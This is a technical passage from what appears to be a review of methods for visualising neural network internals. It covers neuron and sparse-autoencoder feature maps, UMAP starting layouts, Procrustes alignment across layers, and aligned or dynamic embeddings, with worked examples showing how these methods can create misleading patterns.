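The method of Gigante and colleagues, M-PHATE, maps neurons over time. Each point is one neuron after one epoch, a full pass through the training data. M-PHATE computes two kinds of similarity from the z-scored activations $T$. Neurons $i$ and $j$ at the same epoch $\tau$ get

$$K(i, j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|T(\tau,i) - T(\tau,j)\|^{\alpha}}{\sigma_{(\tau,i)}^{\alpha}}\right)$$

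where $\sigma$ is the distance to the neuron's $k$-th nearest neighbour at that epoch and $\alpha$ sets how fast similarity falls off. The same neuron at two epochs $\tau$ and $\upsilon$ gets

$$K(\tau, \upsilon) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|T(\tau,i) - T(\upsilon,i)\|^2}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

with a single bandwidth $\epsilon$ for the whole dataset. All other pairs get zero. The method then imagines a random walk that steps between points in proportion to their similarity. It places two points close together if walks starting from them tend to reach the same places.

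Gigante and colleagues measured how many of a neuron's ten nearest neighbours at the same epoch were still among its ten nearest on the map. M-PHATE kept 26%. Ordinary t-SNE, given all neurons at all epochs as one list of points, kept 6%, and ordinary PHATE kept 5%. With 191 other neurons, random placement would keep about 5%, so the ordinary maps preserved almost nothing about which neurons resembled each other. They did much better at keeping a neuron near itself at neighbouring epochs (96% for t-SNE). A neuron changes little from one epoch to the next, so points for the same neuron at other epochs can fill its list of nearest neighbours. UMAP would probably behave the same way, but Gigante and colleagues didn't test it.

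They also trained eight networks that differed in regularisation or had random labels or pixels, and compared the spread of each network's neurons on the map with the gap between its training and test loss. Networks with larger gaps had less varied neurons, with a rank correlation of −0.98. The correlation was similar (−0.95) when they used training images instead of unseen ones to make the maps. With only eight networks, some of them trained on randomised data, it is unclear how well the spread would predict smaller differences between normal networks.

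*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In MM-PHATE, each point is a neuron at one step of the sequence and one epoch. The paper tested it on a network of 20 neurons trained to predict the direction of a monkey's reach from recordings of its brain. MM-PHATE kept 62% of a neuron's five nearest neighbours at the same step and epoch, compared with 44% for t-SNE, 42% for PCA and 29% for UMAP. With only 19 other neurons, chance is 26%, so the UMAP map was nearly uninformative about which neurons were alike. The test favours MM-PHATE, because its graph links each neuron to its five nearest neighbours at the same step and epoch. But the result also shows that adding more kinds of points to a UMAP map can obscure the comparison a researcher cares about.

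Xie and colleagues also tested the methods on ten artificial neurons whose correct behaviour they knew. Over the epochs, six neurons changed from settling down to oscillating with growing amplitude, while the other four kept settling down. UMAP, t-SNE and PCA mostly showed this growth as a series of widening loops, whereas MM-PHATE drew the oscillations as one shared orbit. MM-PHATE's z-scoring removes differences in amplitude before it measures any distance, so normalisation may explain much of its advantage. UMAP would need the same z-scored input for a fair comparison.

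### DORA

Bykov and colleagues compare neurons only on the images to which they respond most strongly. For each neuron $i$ in a layer, DORA collects a set of images, for instance by taking the strongest one from each of several blocks of data. Let $\mu_j^i$ be the average activation of neuron $j$ on the images of neuron $i$. The $k$ neurons of the layer then give neuron $i$ a profile

$$r_i = (\mu_1^i, \mu_2^i, \dots, \mu_k^i)$$

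and the distance between two neurons depends on the angle between their profiles:

$$d(i, j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \cos(r_i, r_j)}$$

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and each averages 4 on its own images and 3 on the other's. Their profiles are (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a distance of 0.14. If neither responded to the other's images, the distance would be 0.71.

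The images can be real or synthetic. To make a synthetic image, the program starts from noise and adjusts it until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. Synthetic images remove the need for a dataset and can reveal concepts missing from the available data, such as Star Wars. UMAP then uses the table of distances to map the neurons of one layer.

Bykov and colleagues tested the distances on the output neurons of image classifiers, each of which stands for a known class. They correlated the distances with how far apart the class names are in a dictionary hierarchy and in a model of word meanings. The average correlation across eight ImageNet classifiers was 0.50 for DORA's distance with real images, 0.43 for ordinary correlation distance and 0.40 for DORA's distance with synthetic images. Looking only at the strongest responses seems to help when real data are available, but the synthetic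 version does no better than ordinary correlation distance. The test doesn't show how well the distances work for hidden neurons, whose meanings aren't known in advance.

The most convincing result concerns watermarks. In the last hidden layer of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, an outlier-detection program flagged a neuron whose synthetic images resembled Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues pasted random Chinese characters onto ordinary photographs and found that the neuron's activation distinguished the altered photographs from the originals with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The neuron's nearest neighbours also detected the characters, and they formed a cluster on the UMAP map. In another classifier, DenseNet121, an unwanted detector of Latin text survived fine-tuning on chest X-rays, scoring 0.84 before and 0.81 afterwards.

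The pasted-character test is strong evidence because it tests the neurons directly, on images that weren't used to draw the map. DORA also found the outliers from the distances before UMAP flattened them, so the map helped people see the group but wasn't needed to discover it. DORA is poor at detecting neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, because averaging mixes the concepts together. It can also miss an unwanted feature that many neurons share, because those neurons are no longer outliers.

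### Features of sparse autoencoders

Neurons that respond to several concepts are common, so many researchers now map learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features out of a very large number. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the reconstruction of an activation vector $x$ as

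$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction in the layer's activation space, $e_i$ and $c_i$ are the weights and bias used to detect it, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero. The autoencoders trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

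A feature can therefore be mapped in two ways. An activation map treats it like a neuron and compares its values $f_i(x)$ across inputs, so features that fire together appear close together. A direction map compares the vectors $d_i$, so features with similar effects on the reconstruction appear close together. The length of $d_i$ carries little information because doubling it and halving the activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). For this reason, direction maps usually use cosine distance or vectors of length 1.

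A dead feature has a direction but no activation pattern, so it can appear on a map of directions but not on a map of activation patterns. Templeton and colleagues counted features as dead if they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, and found that about 2% were dead in their smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Unless someone removes them, dead features would make up most of the points on a direction map of the largest autoencoder.

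Live features can also be close together on one map but far apart on the other. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trains autoencoders on points around a circle, and each feature fires only on its own arc. With 24 evenly spaced features, adjacent directions are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. A direction map would show the circle, but features whose arcs don't overlap never fire together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares such features to place cells, brain cells that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

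In real language models, the arcs seem to overlap partially. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that features of Llama 3.1 8B cover regions of different sizes on a curved shape. On a curve for temperature, one feature fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Goodfire finds these shapes by grouping features whose firing is interdependent and then examining the space that each group's directions span, so it uses both firing patterns and directions.

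### Clouds and clusters in feature maps

Researchers disagree about how much structure UMAP maps of feature directions contain. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a forum post, argues that these maps are so rich that the directions must carry information beyond the descriptions of individual features. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers that process the gene activity of single cells, but got only structureless clouds.

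The same features had clear structure when Kendiukhov looked at which ones fired together. The measure was pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(i, j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i, j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

which is 3 when two features fire together eight times as often as chance would predict. A clustering program divided the resulting graph for each layer of Geneformer into 6 to 12 groups, with themes such as cell division and metabolism. Drawn as a network, the groups occupied separate regions. That separation is partly built in, since the groups and the drawing come from the same links, but the biological themes come from outside databases and are better evidence.

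Kendiukhov attributes the clouds to the directions being nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0007. This explanation is incomplete because UMAP with 15 neighbours uses only about 0.3% of the pairs among 4,608 features, and an average over all pairs is weak evidence about the closest ones. The average absolute cosine was between 0.033 and 0.040, whereas random directions in 1,152 dimensions would give about 0.024. The directions are therefore not entirely random, even if UMAP shows no groups. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports a more direct test on language models. It groups features by how often they fire together, trains a simple classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction, and repeats the test with random directions. The real directions predicted the groups better, so in that case a feature's direction is related to which features it fires with.

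A map's appearance can't settle the disagreement, because UMAP can produce patches even from a random cloud of points. A better test is whether neighbouring features have related descriptions, since UMAP isn't given the descriptions. Different models and autoencoders may also produce different results.

The choice between directions and activations matters even more when comparing layers. In Geneformer, only 2.5% of the features in the first layer had a matching direction in the next. Yet across pairs of more distant layers, at least 97% of features had a partner in the other layer with a PMI above 3. Comparing activations therefore suggests a much closer connection between layers than comparing directions does. Both numbers need some caution, because separately trained autoencoders can split the same information into different features, and PMI can be very high for rare features that activate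 together only a few times.

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025), Yan, Liu and colleagues compared direction maps across the 26 layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Each layer had about 65,000 features, and they kept those whose automatically written descriptions resembled words from a list of 1,448 everyday concepts. The UMAP maps showed one dense mass in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle and a more connected arrangement near the end. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model moves from general representations to specialised ones and then combines them.

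The paper's second method, a ball mapper graph, gives reason to doubt the change in the number of clusters. The graph covers the points with small balls in the original space and links any two balls that share a point. In the middle layers it showed many small clusters where UMAP showed two. It also showed that UMAP had distorted the distance between two features about music albums that were each other's nearest neighbours. Both methods found that features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in the early layers and better separated in the deep ones, so this finding is more credible. But the descriptions select different features in each layer, so part of any change could come from the selection.

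*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses direction maps to compare models trained on different datasets to detect suicidal ideation in text, and treats the maps as exploratory only. The same caution suits comparisons across layers. Maps of images can be aligned because the same images appear in every layer, but a feature of one autoencoder has no guaranteed counterpart in another, so two feature maps may have no matching points to align.

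## Aligning separate layer maps with a shared starting layout and Procrustes

When every layer's map shows the same images, a researcher can start each image at the same position on every map, and can also turn and scale the finished maps until each image's points lie as close together as possible. Both steps remove meaningless differences, such as one map being upside down, but they can also make layers look more alike than they are.

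### The two-step recipe

Meyes and colleagues first made a UMAP map from the pixels of the 9,984 raw test images, with a minimum distance of 0.8. They used its coordinates as the starting layout for every layer's map, and ran UMAP on each layer's activations with the default settings. They then fitted each finished map to the previous layer's map with the Procrustes function in SciPy, a Python library. They write that this made the maps easier to compare, but they don't measure the improvement.

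They call the higher minimum distance a loosened constraint and don't explain the choice. A likely reason is that images that are neighbours in pixel space may not be neighbours in a later layer, so many have to move. With a minimum distance of 0.1, the pixel map would consist of dense clusters, and a group of images that had to cross one could get stuck. At 0.8 the points are spread more evenly, so a moving group passes close to fewer of them.

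The starting layout also doesn't need fine detail, because UMAP destroys it. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* shows that at the full step size, two linked points less than 1.07 units apart overshoot when they attract each other and end up further apart. The clusters become sharp only because the steps shrink during the run. Keeping the step size constant on the MNIST digits raised the average distance between neighbours on the map from 0.56 to 1.71. The early passes therefore scramble most detail smaller than about one unit, but the broad arrangement can survive.

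### How the program rescales a supplied start

By default, McInnes's current source code rescales each axis of the supplied coordinates separately to fit the same 10-by-10 square it uses for any other starting layout. Version 0.4, from about the time of the study by Meyes and colleagues, did the same.

Every layer starts from the same rescaled pixel map, so the comparison between layers stays fair, but the rescaling changes the map's shape. If the pixel map is 20 units wide and 10 high, rescaling halves its horizontal distances and leaves its vertical ones unchanged. Procrustes alignment can't undo this because it scales both axes by the same factor. Suppose the points on the pixel map vary twice as much horizontally as vertically, and the rescaling makes the two equal. A layer map that never moved from this start would still have a Procrustes distance of 0.1 from the original pixel map.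 Comparing a layer's map with the rescaled coordinates instead measures how far it has moved from the start.

Outliers can also distort the starting layout. If one image lies at 100 on the horizontal axis and all the others lie between 0 and 10, rescaling the axis to a width of 10 squeezes the others into a strip one unit wide. The early passes would then scramble most of their horizontal arrangement.

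The current code also includes a newer procedure, which is optional now and will become the default in a future release. It centres the starting layout and multiplies both axes by the same number, so the layout keeps its proportions. It sets the size by the middle 90% of the points, which span about 12 units for 9,984 images, so a single outlier has little effect. The `graph_edge` option is unsuitable here because it scales the starting layout until the links in the neighbour graph have a chosen typical length. Each layer has its own graph, so each would get a copy of a different size.

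Defaults differ between programs. The R version of UMAP, uwot, stretches the initial coordinates to the range 0 to 10 only if the user asks for it. The scale of the initial coordinates can greatly affect the map. In an example from the uwot notes, a PCA start with a standard deviation of 0.0001 split one of the MNIST clusters under two different seeds, while a standard deviation of 1 gave much better maps. Researchers who use a shared start should therefore state the program, its version and the rescaling.

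### The Procrustes fit

Let $X$ be the reference map and $Y$ the map to be fitted. Each is a table with one row per image and two columns. The fit can shift, scale, rotate and reflect $Y$ to minimise the sum of squared distances between the two points for each image.

The best shift puts the centres of the two maps in the same place, so the first step is to subtract each map's average position from its points. The second step is to divide each map by the square root of its sum of squared coordinates, after which

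$$\|X\|^2 = \|Y\|^2 = 1$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ stands for the sum of all squared entries. The remaining unknowns are a scale factor $s$ and a $2 \times 2$ matrix $R$ that rotates the points and may also reflect them. Since $R$ doesn't change any lengths, the mismatch is

$$\|X - sYR\|^2 = 1 + s^2 - 2s\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top Y R)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For any positive $s$, the best $R$ is the one that makes the trace as large as possible.

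To find it, take the singular value decomposition of the cross-product of the two maps,

$$Y^\top X = U \Sigma V^\top$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are rotations or reflections, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix with two non-negative numbers, the singular values $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Substituting this into the trace gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top Y R) = z_{11}\sigma_1 + z_{22}\sigma_2, \qquad Z = V^\top R^\top U$$

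$Z$ is itself a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is largest when both diagonal entries equal 1, which happens when $R = UV^\top$. Its value is then $\sigma_1 + \sigma_2$, and the mismatch becomes $1 + s^2 - 2s(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)$. This is lowest at $s = \sigma_1 + \sigma_2$, and what remains is the Procrustes distance:

$$D = 1 - (\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)^2$$

SciPy's *_procrustes.py*, by Kucynski and Vazquez-Baeza, follows the same steps and returns $D$ as the "disparity", which ranges from 0, for two maps of the same shape, to 1. Duplicating every image in both maps would leave the singular values and $D$ unchanged, which contradicts the SciPy documentation's statement that the disparity grows with the number of points.

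*Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) uses a version of Procrustes that rotates and reflects one map without scaling it. Its similarity score for two layers equals $\sigma_1 + \sigma_2$ when the maps are centred and scaled as above, so the score contains the same information as $D$.

In two dimensions, Procrustes alignment adjusts only four numbers (two for the shift, one for the scale and one for the angle) and may also reflect the map. A map of 9,984 images has 19,968 coordinates. The alignment can therefore correct an upside-down map, but it can't move one cluster relative to another. It also leaves every point's nearest neighbours unchanged, so the neighbourhood hits that Meyes and colleagues report may depend on the shared start but not on the alignment.

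### Four clusters at the corners of a square

Suppose that a layer sorts the images into four equally large, compact clusters with no links between them, and that UMAP draws them at the corners of a square. The next layer has exactly the same neighbour graph, but in its map the clusters A and B have changed places:

| Cluster | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| B | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
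| C | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| D | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The second map represents the graph as well as the first. No links connect the clusters, so swapping them doesn't lengthen any, and because the clusters are equally large, the total repulsion stays the same.

Both maps are already centred. If one point stands for each cluster, the squared coordinates of each map add up to 8, so scaling to unit size divides the cross-product by 8:

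$$Y^\top X = \frac{1}{8}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 0.5 and 0, so the Procrustes distance is $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. The two graphs are identical, but a researcher might mistake this distance for a major reorganisation between the layers.

If A had swapped with C, at the opposite corner, the distance would have been 0, because this swap is a reflection of the square. Of the 24 ways to place four clusters on the corners, 8 are rotations or reflections of the first map and give a distance of 0, while the other 16 give 0.75. Random placement would therefore produce an average distance of 0.5 between layers with the same graph.

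The aligned picture can also mislead about which clusters moved. The fit is equally good whether Procrustes leaves the second map as it is, so that C and D match, or mirrors it left to right, so that A and B match. A tiny difference in the positions of a few points determines which pair of clusters seems to have swapped places.

With a shared start, the distance would be close to 0. Both runs would begin with A, B, C and D in the same places, and since their graphs are the same, nothing would make the clusters change places in only one run. This result contains no more information about the network than 0.75 did, although it looks more sensible. Suppose that in the second layer's activations A has moved much closer to C than to B, but not close enough for the graph to link them. The graph would be unchanged, so the distance would still be about 0. UMAP's own starting layout might have shown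 the change, because it uses distances in the original data to place unconnected pieces, but a supplied start replaces that step.

The distance $D$ also barely changes when points move within their clusters. Suppose the points in each cluster scatter around their corner with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, and the second map shuffles the points within each cluster. Almost every image then has new neighbours, but $D$ is only about 0.02. $D$ mostly measures whether the clusters are in the same places, and the activations determine those places less than they determine any other part of a UMAP map.

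### What the shared start carries into every layer

The pixel map places images with similar pixels near each other. If trousers and dresses are side by side on it because both are tall and narrow, they may also be side by side on every layer's map, including those of layers that no longer represent the outline. A reader might then think the network had learned that the two classes are related.

Yang's argument that the broad arrangement of a starting layout largely survives is about spectral layouts, which are computed from the layer's own neighbour graph and so already fit it. A pixel layout may fit a late layer's graph poorly, and the links will then move many images. Groups that share enough links end up about the same distance apart wherever they start, unless another cluster blocks them. The starting layout determines how groups that share no links are arranged.

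This makes the late layers of a good classifier the hardest to read. In the early layers, the classes still share many links, and the graph strongly influences which clusters end up next to each other. As the network separates the classes, those links disappear, and the arrangement of the clusters depends more and more on the pixels. This happens in the layers where one would hope to see what the network has learned. Two late layers that both separate the classes well will also have similar maps, even if they represent the relationships between the classes differently.

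Differences that appear despite a shared start are better evidence than similarities. If two clusters begin far apart in both layers' runs and come together in only one, links in that layer's graph probably pulled them together. Random draws can also move clusters slightly, so a researcher should first repeat one layer's run several times from the same start, changing only the random draws, to see how far the clusters move.

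The starting layout can also keep a class split in two, as may have happened with classes 5 and 8 of Kuzushiji-MNIST. Even if a later layer links the two halves, other clusters may stop them from merging, and if all the layers share a starting layout, the same obstacle can recur in every map.

### Changes of size and outliers

Procrustes alignment scales the maps to the same size, which hides differences in how widely they spread. This matters little for interpretation because UMAP has already removed the scale of the activations, but the scaling can also create a difference in size. SciPy's function returns the reference map at unit size and multiplies the other map by $s = \sqrt{1 - D}$, where $D$ is the Procrustes distance, so a worse fit makes the second map smaller. In the four-cluster example, the second map and the gaps between its clusters shrink by half. At a Procrustes distance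 of 0.2, they shrink by about 11%.

If the plots by Meyes and colleagues show the function's output on equal axes, the scale factor could partly explain why classes 3 and 9 of Kuzushiji-MNIST seemed to move closer together in the later layers. A researcher can avoid this by centring the maps, aligning them with the rotation and reflection from SciPy's lower-level function `orthogonal_procrustes`, and ignoring the scale factor it also returns.

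Because the fit minimises squared distances, points far from the centre have more influence than points near it. An image 10 units from the centre has four times the weight of one 5 units away. Suppose most images lie about 5 units from the centre, and UMAP places a group of 100 images 50 units from it. These 100 images have about as much influence on the angle as the other 9,884 together. If the group sits in a different direction on the next layer's map, the fit will turn the whole map to follow it. Duplicates also gain influence, as the SciPy documentation notes, and so do large classes. One remedy is to calculate the shift, angle and reflection without the outliers and apply them to all the points.

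Even without outliers, the fit spreads one cluster's movement over the whole map. If one of ten equally large clusters moves 10 units and the others stay where they are, the centre of the map moves by 1 unit. After centring, the nine stationary clusters seem to have moved 1 unit the other way. Arrows drawn from each image's old position to its new one would show movement in all ten clusters.

### Chained alignment, a fixed reference and a common average

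Meyes and colleagues aligned each layer's map to that of the previous layer. Another option is to align all the maps to a single one, such as that of the first or last layer. The choice doesn't affect the Procrustes distance between any two layers, because the calculation finds the best fit for each pair separately. But it affects how the maps are rotated in the figure, and so where each cluster appears.

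In a chain, any error in the angle carries over to all later layers. The networks of Meyes and colleagues have six layers, so the chain has five steps. If each step has an independent random error of about 5 degrees, the last map is typically off by about 11 degrees, because such errors grow with the square root of the number of steps. Over the 79 steps of an 80-layer language model, the error would typically reach about 44 degrees. Errors in the same direction add up faster. *Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* (2026), which joins overlapping pieces of a network layout by chained rotations, gives an error bound that grows in proportion to the number of steps. It also reports that adjusting all the rotations together afterwards reduced the drift.

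A chain can drift even if every step is perfect. *Random Dot Product Graphs as Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains this for networks that change over time: after a series of changes that returns to its starting point, perfectly aligned positions can come back rotated. The mathematical name for the leftover rotation is holonomy. The same thing can happen with three layers and four clusters:

| Cluster | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
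|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) |

Layers 2 and 3 each fit layer 1 best with no rotation, but layer 3 fits layer 2 best when rotated 45 degrees clockwise. Aligning each map to the previous one therefore draws the third map at a different angle than aligning it directly to the first. The Procrustes distance is 0.5 for all three pairs. With maps this different, no single set of angles is best for every pair.

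A shared starting layout should keep this drift small, because all the maps begin in the same orientation and the alignment only has to correct small rotations. Without one, the choice between a chain and a fixed reference matters more. A chain suits an animation that moves from layer to layer, since it makes each step as smooth as possible. For comparing the first layer with the last, aligning them directly is better. If a distant layer's map fits a fixed reference poorly, its reflection may fit almost as well, as in the four-cluster example. Two adjacent layers with similar maps can then appear as mirror images of each other.

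Generalised Procrustes analysis avoids choosing one layer as the reference. It aligns all the maps to their own average, by finding the rotations $R_m$ and the average map $G$ that minimise

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \|X_m R_m - G\|^2, \qquad G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} X_m R_m$$

where $X_m$ is the map of layer $m$ and $M$ is the number of layers. The program rotates every map to fit the current average, recalculates the average, and repeats both steps until little changes. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) uses a procedure of this kind on the activations of many models, and notes that it reaches only a local minimum.

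An average is useful only if the maps have enough in common. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) used PCA to reduce the activations of five models to the same number of dimensions, then applied the method to them. In the middle of the networks, the shared space did much worse than mappings fitted to one pair of models at a time (scores of 0.26 to 0.40 against 0.56 to 0.67). With UMAP maps, the average can show an arrangement that no layer has. Averaging the two maps of the four-cluster example as they stand puts both A and B at (0, 1), although they are completely separate in both layers.

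### Separating inherited from learned arrangement

The most direct test is to repeat the whole procedure for every layer with several different shared starts, such as the pixel map, the pixel map with some clusters swapped, and a PCA projection of a late layer's activations. If two classes are neighbours in a layer's map whichever start is used, they are probably close because of the layer's graph, but if they are neighbours only when they begin as neighbours, they are close because of the start.

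*The Tree-SNE Tree Exists* (2025) recommends a similar check for a series of t-SNE maps, arguing that structure that persists across different random starts is likely to be trustworthy. Random starts are less suitable for UMAP because they often split clusters. Starting layouts that vary the broad arrangement but keep similar images together would test the arrangement with less risk of splitting clusters.

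The tree-SNE paper also starts each map from the previous finished one, and the same could be done with layers. It proves that a good new layout exists close to the old one if the setting that distinguishes the two maps changes only slightly, but two layers of a network may differ by more than that. Chaining the maps would also carry arbitrary features of an early map into all later ones, while a fixed start at least gives every layer the same initial layout.

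Two sets of Procrustes distances can summarise the results. The first compares each layer's maps from different starts, and the second compares different layers' maps from the same start. Suppose that two layers are 0.05 apart when they share a start, but each layer's own maps are 0.6 apart when the starts differ. The small distance between the layers then comes mostly from the shared start, so it doesn't show that they arrange the classes in the same way. If instead each layer's maps agree across starts to within 0.05 and the two layers are 0.6 apart, the difference comes from their graphs. Since $D$ mostly reflects the positions of whole clusters, it is a poor measure of changes inside them.

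When different starting layouts lead to different arrangements of two clusters, the neighbour graph can show why. The researcher adds up the weights of the links between the two clusters, using the graph that umap-learn makes available after each run. If the total is zero, the graph contains no information about where the clusters belong relative to each other, and any arrangement of them comes from the starting layout or from chance. If the total is substantial but the clusters stay apart in some of the maps, something probably blocked them, and the maps in which they meet are more accurate.

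## Fitting layers together: linked, higher-dimensional and joint maps

Even with a shared starting layout and Procrustes alignment, UMAP fits each layer separately. Researchers have tried to link the layers more closely by penalising movement between neighbouring maps, using more than two dimensions, and fitting one map to all the layers. These methods remove some arbitrary differences between layers, but they can introduce false patterns.

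### Penalising movement between maps

Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2016) added such a penalty to t-SNE in *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE*. They wanted to follow a network through training, with one map per epoch, and found that simpler remedies failed. One was to start each map from the previous one. They tested this on 100 identical copies of one layer's activations for 2,000 MNIST digits, which should have produced 100 identical maps. But the maps changed visibly between the 1st and the 50th, because t-SNE had not converged after 1,000 steps and each new map continued the same optimisation. Across a chain of layers, the same drift could look like gradual processing by the network.

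Dynamic t-SNE fits all the maps at once. With $y_i^{(t)}$ for the position of point $i$ in map $t$, it minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t + \frac{\lambda}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left\| y_i^{(t)} - y_i^{(t+1)} \right\|^2$$

where $C_t$ is the ordinary t-SNE loss of map $t$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each point towards the midpoint between its positions in the previous and next maps.

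Rauber and colleagues tested it on ten clusters that became steadily more compact over ten steps. With no penalty, the clusters jumped around from map to map, even though every map began from the same random layout. With $\lambda = 0.1$ they stayed in place. (The random layout was tiny and contained no information, so this isn't evidence against starting every layer from an informative layout, such as a map of the pixels.)

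Aligned UMAP applies the same idea to UMAP. The user supplies the activation matrices in order and a list of matching rows for each consecutive pair. The layers can have different numbers of neurons, since each keeps its own neighbour graph. According to umap-learn's *How to use AlignedUMAP*, this generally aligns the maps better than using Procrustes or starting each map from the previous one.

The source code, in Debian's copy of version 0.5.3, adds an extra pull whenever a link or a random push moves a point. For point $i$ in map $m$, the pull is

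$$-\lambda \sum_{o \neq 0} e^{-(|o| - 1)}\, g_{i,o} \left( y_i^{(m)} - y_i^{(m+o)} \right)$$

where $o$ is the number of steps to another map and $g_{i,o}$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how many neighbours the point has in common in the two layers. If an image has completely different neighbours in the next layer, the pull between its two positions is zero. Dynamic t-SNE has no such safeguard.

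The `alignment_regularisation` setting sets the strength $\lambda$, and `alignment_window_size` limits how many maps away the pull can reach. A map two steps away has 37% of the weight of an adjacent one, and a map three steps away has 14%. However wide the window, all the more distant maps on one side together have at most 58% of the adjacent map's weight. The loop in this version stops one step short in the forward direction, so with a window of 1, the alignment pulls each layer's points only towards the previous layer and doesn't pull the first layer's points at all.

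The default strength is 0.01, according to umap-learn's *AlignedUMAP for Time Varying Data*. At UMAP's default settings, the program applies the pull to each point about 23 times per pass. Suppose an image has a $g$ of 0.2 and its positions in two adjacent maps are 10 units apart. If no other force opposes the pull and the second position stays fixed, the gap shrinks by about 4.6% per pass at the full step size. After 200 passes with shrinking steps, the gap is about 0.1 units. Clusters that share no links repel each other only weakly at a distance, so almost nothing opposes the pull on them. Even at the default strength, their arrangement in one layer largely follows the neighbouring layers.

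Fitting the maps together also takes longer. In the umap-learn guide, aligning ten overlapping sets of up to 400 digits took 57 seconds. Adding a new map to an existing set took about seven seconds in the same example, but the earlier maps can't adjust to ones added this way, and the alignment is worse.

### How a strong penalty creates continuity

Suppose that a cluster's best position is 0 in the first 20 layers of a 40-layer network and 10 in the last 20. The network changes abruptly between layers 20 and 21. As a simplified model, let each layer's own loss be the squared distance between the cluster's position $x_t$ and its best position $a_t$, and add a penalty of strength $\mu$:

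$$\sum_{t=1}^{40} (x_t - a_t)^2 + \mu \sum_{t=1}^{39} (x_t - x_{t+1})^2$$

Minimising the sum gives these positions around the change:

| Layer | No penalty | $\mu = 1$ | $\mu = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 19 | 0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 21 | 10 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 22 | 10 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| 23 | 10 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

With the strong penalty, the cluster never moves more than 1.6 units between layers. A reader would see a slow drift over a dozen layers and might conclude that the network changes its representation gradually. The cluster also begins to move well before layer 21, so the maps of early layers contain information from later ones. Rauber and colleagues noticed this effect in dynamic t-SNE, where clear separation between clusters in later maps can improve their separation in earlier ones.

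*2-MAP* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested its method on two datasets with nothing in common: four separate clusters in 100 dimensions, and a random walk, which is a continuous path with no clusters. The method adds the distances between matching points, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the UMAP losses of the two maps. At $\alpha = 10^{-2}$, the maps no longer represented the data accurately. The largest weight that kept them accurate was around $10^{-6}$, which produced essentially ordinary UMAP maps with no useful alignment.

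Liu and colleagues use this to choose the weight automatically. They run ordinary UMAP ten times from random starts and record the average loss and its standard deviation, leaving out the repulsion between unlinked points because it always favours wider gaps. They then start with $\alpha = 0.1$ and divide it by ten until the aligned maps' loss is no more than one standard deviation above the average. This is better than choosing the weight by eye, but the test is lenient. Random starts tend to give poor maps, so an aligned map can pass while being worse than one from a spectral start. The loss is also a sum over all points, so it can hide errors in a small class.

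In one example, Liu and colleagues compared the last two layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, after training it to recognise 196 models of car. On the training images, the maps aligned well and showed pairs of similar cars that nearly merged in the earlier layer but were separate in the final one. On the validation images, the procedure chose such a small weight that the maps did not align. Because this automatic procedure can leave maps unaligned, it is safer than one that always produces a smooth sequence.

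The penalty makes a linked series stable by design, so its stability is not evidence that the maps are accurate. Vernier, Garcia and colleagues (2020) therefore studied how visual quality relates to stability in *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques*, which compares 11 methods on 10 datasets.

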